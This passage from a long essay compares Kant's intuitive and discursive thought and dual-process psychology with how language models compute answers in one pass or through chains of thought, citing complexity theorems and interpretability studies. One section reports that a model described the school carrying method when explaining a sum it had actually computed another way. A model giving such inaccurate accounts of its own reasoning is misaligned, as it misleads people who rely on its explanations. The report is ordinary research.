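A better test is whether a model can do what Kant introduced the categories to explain. Someone who stands close to a large house sees its parts one after another, but she takes them to exist at the same time. When she watches a ship drift downstream, she also sees its positions one after another, but she takes that order to belong to the events themselves. Kant thinks she needs the concept of cause to tell the two cases apart.

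Text, too, can present events out of order. "The bridge collapsed. A lorry had hit it" mentions the collapse before the collision that preceded it. Current language models have little trouble with examples like this, so they are not simply confusing the order of words with the order of events. But the word "had" marks the collision as earlier, and people have written countless similar sentences. A harder test would describe an unfamiliar device, change one of its parts, and ask what else would change and what would stay the same. A model that did well on many such questions would be treating the device as one object governed by rules, and it would then be hard to say what the supposedly missing categories would add.

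A strict Kantian would still answer that a model that learned about causes from text learned only how people usually describe events. Kant thinks the concept of cause involves necessity, which no amount of experience can supply. This is his reply to David Hume, who traced our idea of cause to habit. But a Humean would say that people are in the same position as the model, and testing what either can do won't settle that dispute.

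The lack of intuitions may be a more serious problem than the lack of categories. A model trained only on text has processed many descriptions of mugs but has never been given a particular mug through the senses. Kant says that thoughts without content are "empty" (A51/B75), and he might well say this of such a model. The objection is weaker for a model that also takes in images. Even empty thought uses concepts, so a model capable only of empty thought would lack knowledge of objects but could still be discursive.

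### What Kant's distinction can sort

Kant's distinction separates finite minds, which depend on something given to them, from an infinite mind that would not. The woman who remembers 408, her neighbour with the partial products, the Apperception Engine and a language model are all finite in this sense, as would be any future machine that needed data. Greater speed or knowledge would not change this, because the two kinds of understanding do not differ by degree.

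Kant's distinction is much less useful for comparing finite minds with one another. It can raise the question of whether a system uses concepts at all, which matters for thermostats and perhaps for Landecker's classifier, but the answer depends on whether concept use requires consciousness. For systems that do use concepts, the distinction does not show which are quick, which work in steps, or which can give their reasons. A language model gets the same label whether it answers 408 immediately or writes out 340 and 68 first, so the label cannot help predict which answer is more likely to be right.

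## Fast and slow thinking in human psychology

Kant's distinction puts the woman who remembers 408 in the same class as the neighbour who works it out. Psychologists instead class remembering the answer as intuitive thinking (also called System 1 or Type 1) and working it out as deliberate thinking (System 2 or Type 2). Deliberate thinking is their nearest equivalent of discursive thought. Theories that divide thinking in this way are called dual-process theories.

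The standard example is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

On the traditional account, which Bago and De Neys (2017) call default-interventionist, automatic thinking first produces the answer 10 cents, and slower thinking may then correct it. Most people don't correct it, because deliberation is hard work and they already have an answer. The account covers problems in which the tempting answer conflicts with logic or arithmetic. Fast thinking can be right on other problems, such as 2 + 2. On this account, people who answer the 10-cent problem correctly also thought of 10 cents first and then corrected it.

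### Features and definitions

Psychologists attribute many features to each type. Type 1 thinking is fast, effortless, unconscious and associative. It starts automatically, and several Type 1 processes can run at once. Type 2 thinking is slow, effortful, conscious and rule-based. People start it deliberately, and its processes run one at a time.

The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the theory's best-known defenders, defined the two types of process much more narrowly in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever the right stimulus appears and need no control. Type 2 processes need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. They let people reason about imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. According to Evans and Stanovich, other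 features, including speed, often accompany the two types but do not define them.

By this definition, a quick thought can be Type 2. Alice knew within a moment that 17 × 24 isn't 568, but she presumably held a rough product briefly in working memory while she compared it with 568.

Because the narrow definition says that Type 2 thinking needs working memory, evidence that a busy working memory disrupts Type 2 thinking is less impressive. Evidence about which answers each type of thinking can produce would be more informative.

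### Load, deadlines and ability

If people need deliberation to reach 5 cents, they should do worse when they can't deliberate. Experimenters test this by imposing a tight deadline or a cognitive load, a second task such as remembering something while solving the problem. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports that both constraints have often made the supposedly deliberate answer less common. People who give that answer also tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability.

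Later studies found smaller effects, and some large replications found none. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. Researchers who study cooperation disagree about whether deliberation makes people more or less generous. A 2019 analysis of many such experiments found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised generous choices by only 3.1% on average.

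The link with cognitive ability is ambiguous. People with high scores might be better at correcting an initial answer of 10 cents, or they might be more likely to think of 5 cents first. Both lead to the same final answer, so an experimenter has to find out what they thought first.

### What people answer first

Valerie Thompson and colleagues published a two-response design in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same problem again and take as long as they like before giving a final answer. Bago and De Neys used this design in four experiments in *Fast logic?*, with deadlines and memory loads to keep deliberation out of the first answer. They then ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1* (2019).

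In these studies and others like them, more than half of the correct final answers were already correct at the first response. The traditional account predicts the opposite, that most people who end up right will have started out wrong. Some people did replace a wrong first answer with a right one, but De Neys describes this as rare. Correct answers of any kind were fairly uncommon, and many participants were wrong both times, so the result doesn't mean that most people find the puzzle easy.

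Bago and De Neys found that participants could usually justify correct final answers but often struggled to justify correct first responses. Fast answers therefore did tend to come without reasons that participants could state, as the traditional list of features would suggest. The mistake was to assume that fast answers to such problems would be wrong.

The wrong answer is also less clearly intuitive than it looks. In a commentary on De Neys, the psychologist Mike Oaksford points out that 10 cents is an intermediate step in the solution. If *x* is the price of the bat and *y* the price of the ball, then *x* + *y* = 1.10 and *x* − *y* = 1.00. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*y* = 0.10, so *y* = 0.05. A person who answers 10 cents may have subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 and stopped one step too early. She may even be able to describe the subtraction, in which case she took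 a step to reach her answer and can give a reason for it, though a bad one.

Critics can object that the first answers involved deliberation. In another commentary, David March, Michael Olson and Lowell Gaertner note that it takes several seconds to understand a problem like this one, by which time slow thinking is probably under way. De Neys replies that the two-response studies combined deadlines with loads, whereas the older studies that supported the traditional view usually relied on one or the other, and that harsher constraints typically didn't change the results. But he concedes that nobody can rule out deliberation completely, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how much load would separate the two types. This is also a problem for the traditional account, because no experiment could refute it if any correct answer under pressure can count as hidden deliberation.

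It is also unclear what the quick correct answers are based on. Simon Handley and colleagues suggest that people who judge an argument correctly at speed may be responding to its surface features, such as whether the conclusion repeats words from the premises, rather than its logic. De Neys thinks it more likely that years of schooling have made some of the relevant principles automatic, and that the quick answer reflects at least part of what a deliberate reasoner would consider. He accepts that the question is open and that there is little direct evidence so far that practice explains the quick answers.

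### De Neys's two criticisms and his model

De Neys uses the two-response studies to argue against exclusivity, his term for the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. If that were true, a person's System 1 could answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem but never 5 cents. The studies count against this, and De Neys reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas and for choices between selfishness and sharing.

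His second criticism concerns the switch from fast to slow thinking. Kahneman and others proposed that System 2 monitors System 1 and steps in when it detects a conflict. But if only System 2 can produce the answer of 5 cents, System 2 must already be active before anyone can notice that 10 cents conflicts with that answer, so the conflict can't be what activates it.

De Neys considers several explanations of how people switch from fast to slow thinking and rejects them all. System 2 might always run at low effort, but if low effort is enough to find the puzzle's correct answer, 5 cents, then the puzzle doesn't need hard thinking. A third system might compare the outputs of the other two, but it would still have to wait for System 2. Both systems might run all the time, but this would waste the effort that fast thinking is meant to save. Finally, people might never switch without outside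 help, which is coherent but doesn't explain how some people solve the puzzle on their own.

His own model lets System 1 produce both answers. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on how well practice has tied it to that sort of problem. Uncertainty is then

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|,

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. When *U* rises above a threshold, deliberation begins. Deliberation changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one intuition or finding a reason for the other, and it ends when *U* falls below the threshold again.

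Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If 10 cents has a strength of 0.8 and 5 cents a strength of 0.3, uncertainty is 0.5, and the person answers 10 cents without deliberating. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, uncertainty is 0.9, so she stops to think. She may then notice that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20. If that lowers the strength of 10 cents to 0.1, uncertainty falls to 0.6 and she answers 5 cents.

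The model explains why people can be uneasy about a wrong answer and still give it. In one well-known problem, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from a tray. The small tray has 1 red marble out of 10, and the large one has 9 out of 100. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the small tray gives them a better chance. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles and is the better choice. People who give the wrong answer to problems like the first are generally slower and less confident than they are on the control version. Some studies didn't find this, but several did, even when people had to do a demanding second task at the same time. These people seem to have had some sense of the right answer without deliberating.

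Some details of the model need work. Two barely noticeable intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two compelling ones with strengths of 0.9. De Neys suggests that multiplying *U* by both strengths might fix this, which would give 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. But when a problem is so unfamiliar that no intuition arises, the revised formula gives zero, so deliberation would never start, whereas the original formula makes uncertainty highest in that case. Miroslav Sirota argues, and De Neys agrees, that the model also needs some way to weigh the downsides of continuing to deliberate, because without one, someone who can't resolve a conflict would go on thinking forever.

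Research on how children understand other people's beliefs is harder to reconcile with De Neys's account. Jason Low, Stephen Butterfill and John Michael describe an experiment in which children learned that a character called Ed had a false belief, and then bet on which of two slides he would come down. Younger children bet everything on the wrong slide, yet they looked towards the right one just before he appeared. Low and colleagues treat the looking as fast and the betting as slow, and they see no sign of the uncertainty that should have triggered slow thinking. De Neys replies that the looking shows how much fast thinking can do, which supports his case against exclusivity. The looking does support his case, but his reply doesn't explain the confident bets unless they were quick and automatic too.

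### Whether there are two types at all

Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that De Neys is repairing a theory that psychologists should abandon. In their view, the puzzle about switching arises only because the theory assumes two systems. They prefer a model in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in each kind of situation. For example, a student who loses marks by trusting her first hunch on word problems may learn to check her answers to them, and psychologists can describe this without mentioning two systems.

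Melnikoff and Bargh add that assigning the student's learning to either system creates a paradox. If System 2 learns when to deliberate, it has to be active before it can decide to become active. If System 1 learns this, they say, it can't do so while the person is ignoring it. The second half of this argument is weak. The student can disregard a hunch while the process that produced it continues and learns from the result. De Neys's model requires System 1 to stay active throughout deliberation.

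Melnikoff and Bargh's objection to the list of features is more serious. Dual-process theories assume that speed, lack of effort and lack of intention occur together often enough to reflect a single underlying dimension. Melnikoff and Bargh say that nobody has tried to show this, and that researchers have documented many processes with some of these features but not others. Some fast processes are intentional, and some unintentional ones take effort. For example, an unwanted worry during an exam may leave a student less able to hold numbers in mind, so it would count as automatic because it is unintentional, but as controlled because it takes effort.

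The features could still be correlated despite such cases, just as live birth and milk production are correlated even though the platypus lays eggs and produces milk. To find out, researchers would have to measure the features separately across a large and varied sample of mental processes and see how strongly they correlate. But it was up to dual-process theorists to do this, since they claim that the features form two bundles.

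The defenders' replies differ. Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak call exclusivity a straw man that reasoning researchers gave up about two decades ago. Psychologists already knew in the 1970s that practice can make controlled processes automatic, and Stanovich and Toplak mention statistics teachers who find the basic rules of probability so obvious that they can't understand why students struggle. De Neys doubts their dates, pointing out that Stanovich and a colleague argued in 2000 that abler people do better on such puzzles because the right answers take demanding deliberation. He thinks theorists expected automatic logic only from the occasional expert. Despite this disagreement about the history, both sides now reject exclusivity.

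De Neys defends the framework in much weaker terms than its name suggests. He agrees with Melnikoff and Bargh that no evidence shows that the two sorts of thinking differ in kind, and says his criticisms apply equally to theories with only one sort. He also admits that he has no strict definition to separate intuition from deliberation. He keeps the labels because they help researchers organise and communicate their ideas, and he denies that they hold research back. This is a reasonable defence of the labels, but it doesn't show that they refer to two mechanisms.

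The narrower definition holds up better against Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism, because it allows for fast processes that need working memory. However, under this definition, slowness and awareness often accompany Type 2 thinking but don't define it, so a slow answer is at most weak evidence of how a person reached it.

### Intuition and discursive thought as one system

Intuition and deliberation may never work separately, even if they differ. Nosal (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Intuition, Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the two form one integrated system. On his account, a quick, unconscious grasp of the whole situation evolved first, conscious analysis developed on top of it, and both are now always active. Conscious thought is then like the figure in a picture, and intuition is like the much larger background that the figure cannot exist without.

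Nosal draws on Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, who thought that sudden insight is only the final result of unconscious processing. Someone who has puzzled over the bat-and-ball problem may suddenly realize that the ball costs 5 cents, after a good deal of mental work she could not report.

Two kinds of thought can be integrated and still be worth distinguishing. The heart and lungs form one system, but doctors still need to know which has failed. Nosal also uses "intuition" so broadly that he extends it to amoebas, which respond to their surroundings as a whole although they have no nervous system. If everything alive has intuition, the word is little help in distinguishing one human judgement from another.

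The more modest version of the claim is convincing. Even the neighbour who works through partial products doesn't deliberate about everything. She recognises the digits, recalls that 17 × 2 is 34, and senses that a total of 408 looks about right. De Neys similarly writes that any split between the two modes is somewhat artificial, because each keeps affecting the other. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of her calculation were automatic than whether all of it was.

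### What AI research has borrowed

AI researchers often call a language model's immediate answer "System 1" and its written reasoning "System 2", and some have given models puzzles like the bat and ball. It is less clear how closely these researchers follow the psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how papers on language models cite psychological research. Of 25,843 papers from seven leading AI conferences and journals, most from 2023 and 2024, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract. About a quarter of these, 1,006 papers, cited at least one work of psychology, and together they cited 2,544 such works.

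None of the ten psychology works that AI researchers cited most often is about dual-process theory. Four are about measurement, such as how to calculate whether two people labelled the same data the same way, and three are about the ability to understand what others believe. The work closest to fast and slow thinking is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 paper on heuristics and biases, which describes the errors people make when they judge probabilities by rules of thumb. These researchers therefore seem to use psychology more for its methods than for its theories of reasoning.

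This citation count can't show how widely the two labels have spread, because Jiang and colleagues left out works that their database classified under both computer science and psychology, and because it misses every paper that uses "System 2" without citing a psychologist. They warn that AI researchers who understand psychological theories only superficially may keep returning to the same few because they are familiar rather than suitable. Fast and slow thinking seems an obvious candidate, since many people know it from Kahneman's bestseller.

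Most readers take from that book the default-interventionist version, in which fast thinking makes the mistakes and slow thinking catches them. Psychologists still defend parts of it. Stanovich and Toplak accept that deliberation sometimes overrides a first answer, but say that older work exaggerated how often. No one in the exchange with De Neys argues that people can reach the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem only by deliberating. An engineer who uses "System 2" to mean only that a model takes longer doesn't contradict any of them. But if she infers that the model's quick answers must come from a process that can't get such problems right, she relies on an assumption that De Neys and Stanovich have both given up for people. She could adopt Evans and Stanovich's definition instead, but would then have to decide what counts as working memory in a language model.

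## How a language model computes an answer at once or in steps

The most obvious candidate for a language model's working memory is the text it writes, which it can read back much as a person reads notes on a scratchpad. Riedmiller (2025) makes this comparison in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*. Many AI researchers go further and treat what the model computes in a single forward pass as intuitive thought, and what it computes through written intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, as discursive thought.

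In 1988, decades before today's language models, Paul Smolensky drew a similar distinction while defending connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. He divided the mind into a conscious rule interpreter, which applies rules that people can put into words, and an intuitive processor. A beginner in German may recite the rule for a verb ending and then apply it, while a fluent speaker just produces the ending. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens the pair to Kahneman's two systems, but Smolensky didn't base his distinction on the number of steps. According to *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), the numbers in a connectionist network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so we shouldn't expect to find the grammar rule in the fluent speaker's intuitive processor. Smolensky also hoped to explain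 the rule interpreter in connectionist terms, as the title of *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) suggests, so that both kinds of thinking would run on the same sort of network.

Recent writers apply the labels System 1 and System 2 in incompatible ways. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likens the way a model produces words to System 1, because each word takes only "a single wave of propagation". *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, also likens ordinary language models such as GPT-4 to System 1, and reserves System 2 for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. But Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls GPT-4 and related models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time. His System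 1 models are classifiers, such as spam filters, that reach a decision in one pass or a few. He estimates that they take 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes half a second to five seconds.

GPT-4 is System 1 in one guide and System 2 in the other, although the two guides agree about how it works. Li and colleagues classify a model by whether it works through intermediate steps before it answers, while Roitman goes by whether the whole output takes more than a few passes. The mapping therefore does poorly on the first test, agreement between users. It could still do well on the third test if one pass and many passes differ in a way that explains what each can do.

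### What happens in a forward pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer's computation layer by layer. The prompt "17 × 24 =", for example, might consist of four tokens. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to one for its position. Without the position vector, the network would have a hard time distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

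The vectors then go through a series of layers. The first part of a layer, called attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices that training has fixed. The relevance of position *j* to position *i* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*,

where *q*ᵢ is the query at position *i*, *k*ⱼ is the key at position *j*, and *d* is the length of the key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position *i* receives the average of the values, weighted accordingly. This is how information about 17 and 24 can reach the position of the equals sign, where the network has to produce the answer.

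The second part of the layer is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so later layers can still use information from earlier ones. After the last layer, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position.

A computer can process every position in a layer at the same time, but it cannot start the second layer until it has the output of the first. The number of layers therefore fixes the serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and every prompt goes through all 96, regardless of its length or difficulty. A prompt of two thousand tokens takes far more arithmetic than a prompt of ten, but the computer does the extra arithmetic in parallel.

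Engineers chose this design because it lets them train on many tokens at once, which they need to do to build very large models. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) speculates that any architecture as easy to run in parallel may be about as shallow.

### Following a chain of pointers

Writing tokens before answering adds depth to a model's computation, because when the model reads a token back, the result of the last layer becomes an input to the first. If a model with *L* layers writes *t* tokens before it answers, up to about *L* × (*t* + 1) layers can run in sequence. For GPT-3 and a chain of 200 tokens, that is 19,296 layers instead of 96. In an ordinary transformer, only the written token passes from the last layer back to the first. Each layer can also use the internal vectors of earlier positions, but only those from lower layers.

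Suppose eight numbered boxes each contain a note with the number of another box. Box 1 holds the number 5, box 2 holds 7, box 3 holds 8, box 4 holds 6, box 5 holds 3, box 6 holds 1, box 7 holds 4, and box 8 holds 2. Someone starts at box 1 and follows six notes. Where does she end up?

A model that writes out its steps would write 5, 3, 8, 2, 7, 4, and answer 4. For each token, it only has to find the box whose number matches the last token and copy its note. Attention is well suited to this because the last token can supply the query and the box numbers can supply the keys. Following six thousand notes would take six thousand tokens, but no pass would have to do more than before.

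A model that answers immediately has to make all the lookups between its first layer and its last. The simplest method would use at least one layer for each note, but there is a shortcut. In the first round, every box looks up the note in the box it points to, which shows where two notes lead. Box 1 now leads to box 3. In the next round the network repeats the trick with the new pointers, which shows where four notes lead, and box 1 leads to box 2. Two more notes lead from box 2 to box 4. That makes three rounds instead of six, and ten rounds of doubling would cover 1,024 notes. (The trick is easiest when every position can draw on every other. Most language models let a position draw only on itself and earlier ones.)

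So a model with 96 layers isn't limited to 96 steps of reasoning in a pass, at least for problems that have such shortcuts. But the doubling method still needs more rounds as the chain gets longer, even if the number grows slowly. Since a network has a fixed number of layers, the method will fail on a long enough chain. Whether some cleverer method would always succeed is a question for complexity theory.

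### What the theorems say

Complexity theorists group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows. The circuits can grow wider, and each gate can have any number of inputs. They may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

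Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2022 that a single forward pass stays within TC⁰. Their proof replaces each part of a layer with an equivalent small circuit. Attention has to average many numbers, and majority gates let a circuit add up a long list in a constant number of steps. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant.

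The companion result concerns written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens on an input of length *n*. They prove that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME\*(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²),

where TIME stands for the problems a conventional computer can solve in that many steps, up to a constant factor, and the asterisk means that the bound also ignores logarithmic factors. If the number of tokens is allowed to grow as any fixed power of *n*, both ends of the line become P. Transformers with that many written steps can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

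To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records only one step of the machine, giving the symbol written, the direction moved, and the new state. To recover the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then. A chess player can use a list of moves to work out which piece is on a square in much the same way.

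*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits. With *T* written steps, a transformer of constant depth can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates, however deep the circuit is. One can picture the model writing down the output of one gate at a time.

What a model can compute depends a good deal on the number of steps it takes. Tracking which of five cups hides a ball through a long series of swaps probably requires more than one pass, but a chain as long as the list of swaps is enough. A chain that grows only as the logarithm of the input, about ten tokens for a thousand boxes, adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem that it would help with, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it leaves the model within TC⁰.

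The theorems have several assumptions and limits:

- Both assume that the numbers inside the network have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Real networks use a fixed precision, such as 16 bits, which is stricter in the long run.
- The 2023 construction uses an idealised form of attention, which averages only the highest-scoring positions. It also needs slightly unusual rules for masking and for rescaling vectors. The upper limits hold without these.
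- The results concern exact solutions to problems of every size. One pass may solve all the instances anyone cares about.
- The construction shows that suitable weights exist, which doesn't mean that training will find them.

The idealised attention is probably the least worrying of these. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, if there is no limit on the length of their output.

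A larger gap is that nobody has proved that TC⁰ and P are different. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that they are, but if they were the same, Merrill and Sabharwal's two theorems would not show that written steps add anything. The case that written steps add power is firmer for networks of fixed precision. Without written steps, these networks can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and provably cannot decide whether most of the digits in a string are ones. With enough written steps, the networks can decide this and do much more.

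Limited network depth does not explain a model's wrong answer to 17 × 24, because multiplication is in TC⁰ for numbers of any length.

### Steps inside a single pass

The mapping is imperfect because a forward pass does not always go straight from question to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal workings of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with features, components whose activity people can often interpret, and traced which features influenced which.

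Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, and features for Texas became active as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. To check that these features affected the answer, the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. A more direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer. The forward pass therefore contained both something like a remembered answer and something like a two-step inference.

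In another case, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the line ended in "habit" instead. These results show that the model was looking more than one word ahead.

The third case was 36 + 59. One group of features computed the approximate sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had an intermediate result and could state a reason for its answer, but that reason did not describe how it had computed the answer.

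The replacement network only approximates the original, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the examples they understood best. Still, the interventions on "Texas" and "rabbit" changed the answers in the expected way, which is good evidence that one pass can at least sometimes contain an intermediate conclusion. That also complicates the idea that only written text can serve as working memory, since the network held "Texas" long enough to use it.

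Equating intuitive thought with a single forward pass and discursive thought with a chain of thought has another problem, because a forward pass also produces each token in the chain. When a model writes "17 × 20 = 340", it computes 340 in one pass or a few. If it can't manage that, it may write 17 × 2 = 34 first. A chain therefore divides a large step into smaller ones, but each of these is still "intuitive" by the mapping's definition. Smolensky's proposal that conscious rule-following runs on the same sort of network as intuition describes this arrangement rather well.

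### Steps without text

Some models add sequential steps of computation without writing anything a person could read. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A standard language model reduces its final vector to one token and uses that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the vector itself back in instead. The vector can carry more information than a single token and may represent several possible continuations at once.

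A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters that lets users choose how many times the block runs (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). The serial depth of a pass through such a model depends on the number of repetitions as well as the number of layers.

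*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can do anything a chain of thought can do deterministically in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number is only logarithmic. The boxes example suggests why. If each written token records one move, ten tokens follow ten notes. A loop updates every position at once, so it can double the number of notes followed in each round and reach 1,024 after ten rounds. These results again concern what some network could do, and they don't show that trained looped models reason better.

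The mapping does not fit such models well. They are discursive if the word means going through many steps, but not if it means stating those steps in words. The difference was easy to overlook in ordinary language models, because writing was the only way they could take more steps than their layers allowed.

### Turning slow answers into fast ones

Training can move work from many steps to one. A well-known example comes from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no program can examine them all. AlphaGo used one network to pick out promising moves in a position and another to estimate who was winning. It combined these with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and records how well each turns out.

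The search has to choose between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. Li and colleagues give a standard formula, which scores a move as

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *w* is the total reward from that move so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much to favour the unfamiliar. Suppose *c* is 1, one move has won 6 of 10 tries, and another has won 1 of 2. The first scores about 1.10 and the second about 1.61, so the search tries the second next. AlphaGo used a variant that also favours the moves its network suggests.

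Riedmiller interprets this as System 1 guiding which options System 2 explores. That fits, but System 2 also influences System 1. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), by Thomas Anthony and colleagues, describes a method called expert iteration. A network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network is then trained to predict those moves. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind used much the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

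DeepMind's tests give some idea of how much of search's strength can be trained into a network. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength, and 3,055 when its network alone chose each move in a single pass. The earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015 had scored 3,144 with search. The new network alone was therefore nearly as strong as the older program with search, but it would still have lost almost every game to AlphaGo Zero with search.

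Training can sometimes teach a language model to give an answer directly when it previously needed written steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a small model to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. The model ended up multiplying two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps, while ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues trained a model to give directly what it had previously produced by several slower methods, but this didn't work for chains of thought on mathematical word problems.

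Depth limits what this kind of training can achieve. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a shallow network can in principle do it without written steps, and Deng's model shows that training can sometimes produce a network that does. No amount of training would let a single pass solve a problem outside TC⁰ at every size, though it might solve all the small cases. Within that limit, whether a model answers 408 at once or in steps can depend as much on its training as on the sum, as it can for people who have memorised their tables.

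### One mechanism or two

Riedmiller thinks that intelligence needs two kinds of inference for computational reasons, not because of how human brains happen to work. She identifies System 1 with neural networks and System 2 with symbolic systems that apply explicit rules, such as ordinary computer programs. She argues that an intelligent reasoner should be able to solve any solvable problem given unlimited time and memory, which a program can do but a single pass through a network cannot. The reasoner should also do as well as possible when time is short, which requires approximation.

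Her example of the second requirement is finding the smallest set of shops that together stock every kind of candy bar. For a problem of size 100, the exact method she considers takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. The simple rule of always going next to the shop with the most bars still missing from the collection takes about 10,000 steps. At one step per second, that is under three hours instead of 4 × 10²² years. A collector who follows the rule may visit more shops than necessary, but never more than about 5.6 times the minimum.

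This is a good argument for having both exact and approximate methods, but a weaker one for having two systems, because the shop rule is itself an explicit, step-by-step procedure. Riedmiller notices this, and says that finding such rules is hard and calls for quicker, pattern-based guesses. That seems right, but approximate answers can still come from explicit steps, and Deng's multiplication model nearly always gives exact answers with no written steps.

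She also cites a system by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues (2024) for solving visual puzzles. It first has a language model write programs that might explain the examples, then runs them to see which ones fit. If none fits, it has a language model guess the answer directly. The two methods tended to solve different puzzles, and together they did better than either alone. However, a neural network wrote both the programs and the guesses, so the two methods don't correspond to symbolic and neural.

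The 2023 theorem is the main difficulty for Riedmiller's view. If a transformer that reads its own output can solve every problem in P, the second kind of inference need not be a separate component. She grants that language models with a chain of thought are as powerful as any computer in theory, but doubts that they use this power. One of her reasons is a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, in which reasoning models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain length, even when the prompt included the solution method. This is evidence about those particular models, and a high failure rate on long puzzles may simply come from occasional errors in individual steps. A reasoner that gets 99.9% of its steps right and never checks them will complete a thousand steps without error only about 37% of the time.

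On the third test, the mapping does point to something real. A model that writes intermediate tokens has more serial depth than one that doesn't, which explains how writing can help with long chains of dependent steps. Kahneman's labels offered no comparable explanation of how people multiply. But serial depth is a matter of degree, so a model can write no intermediate tokens, or six, or six thousand, and the theorems don't set a number at which intuition ends. Readers can't tell from either label how deep a computation is, and "System 1" also suggests a crude guess, though an answer computed in one pass need not be one. For the boxes, knowing how many notes there are to follow and whether the network has a shortcut is more useful than either label.

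## Experiments that look for fast and slow thinking in language models

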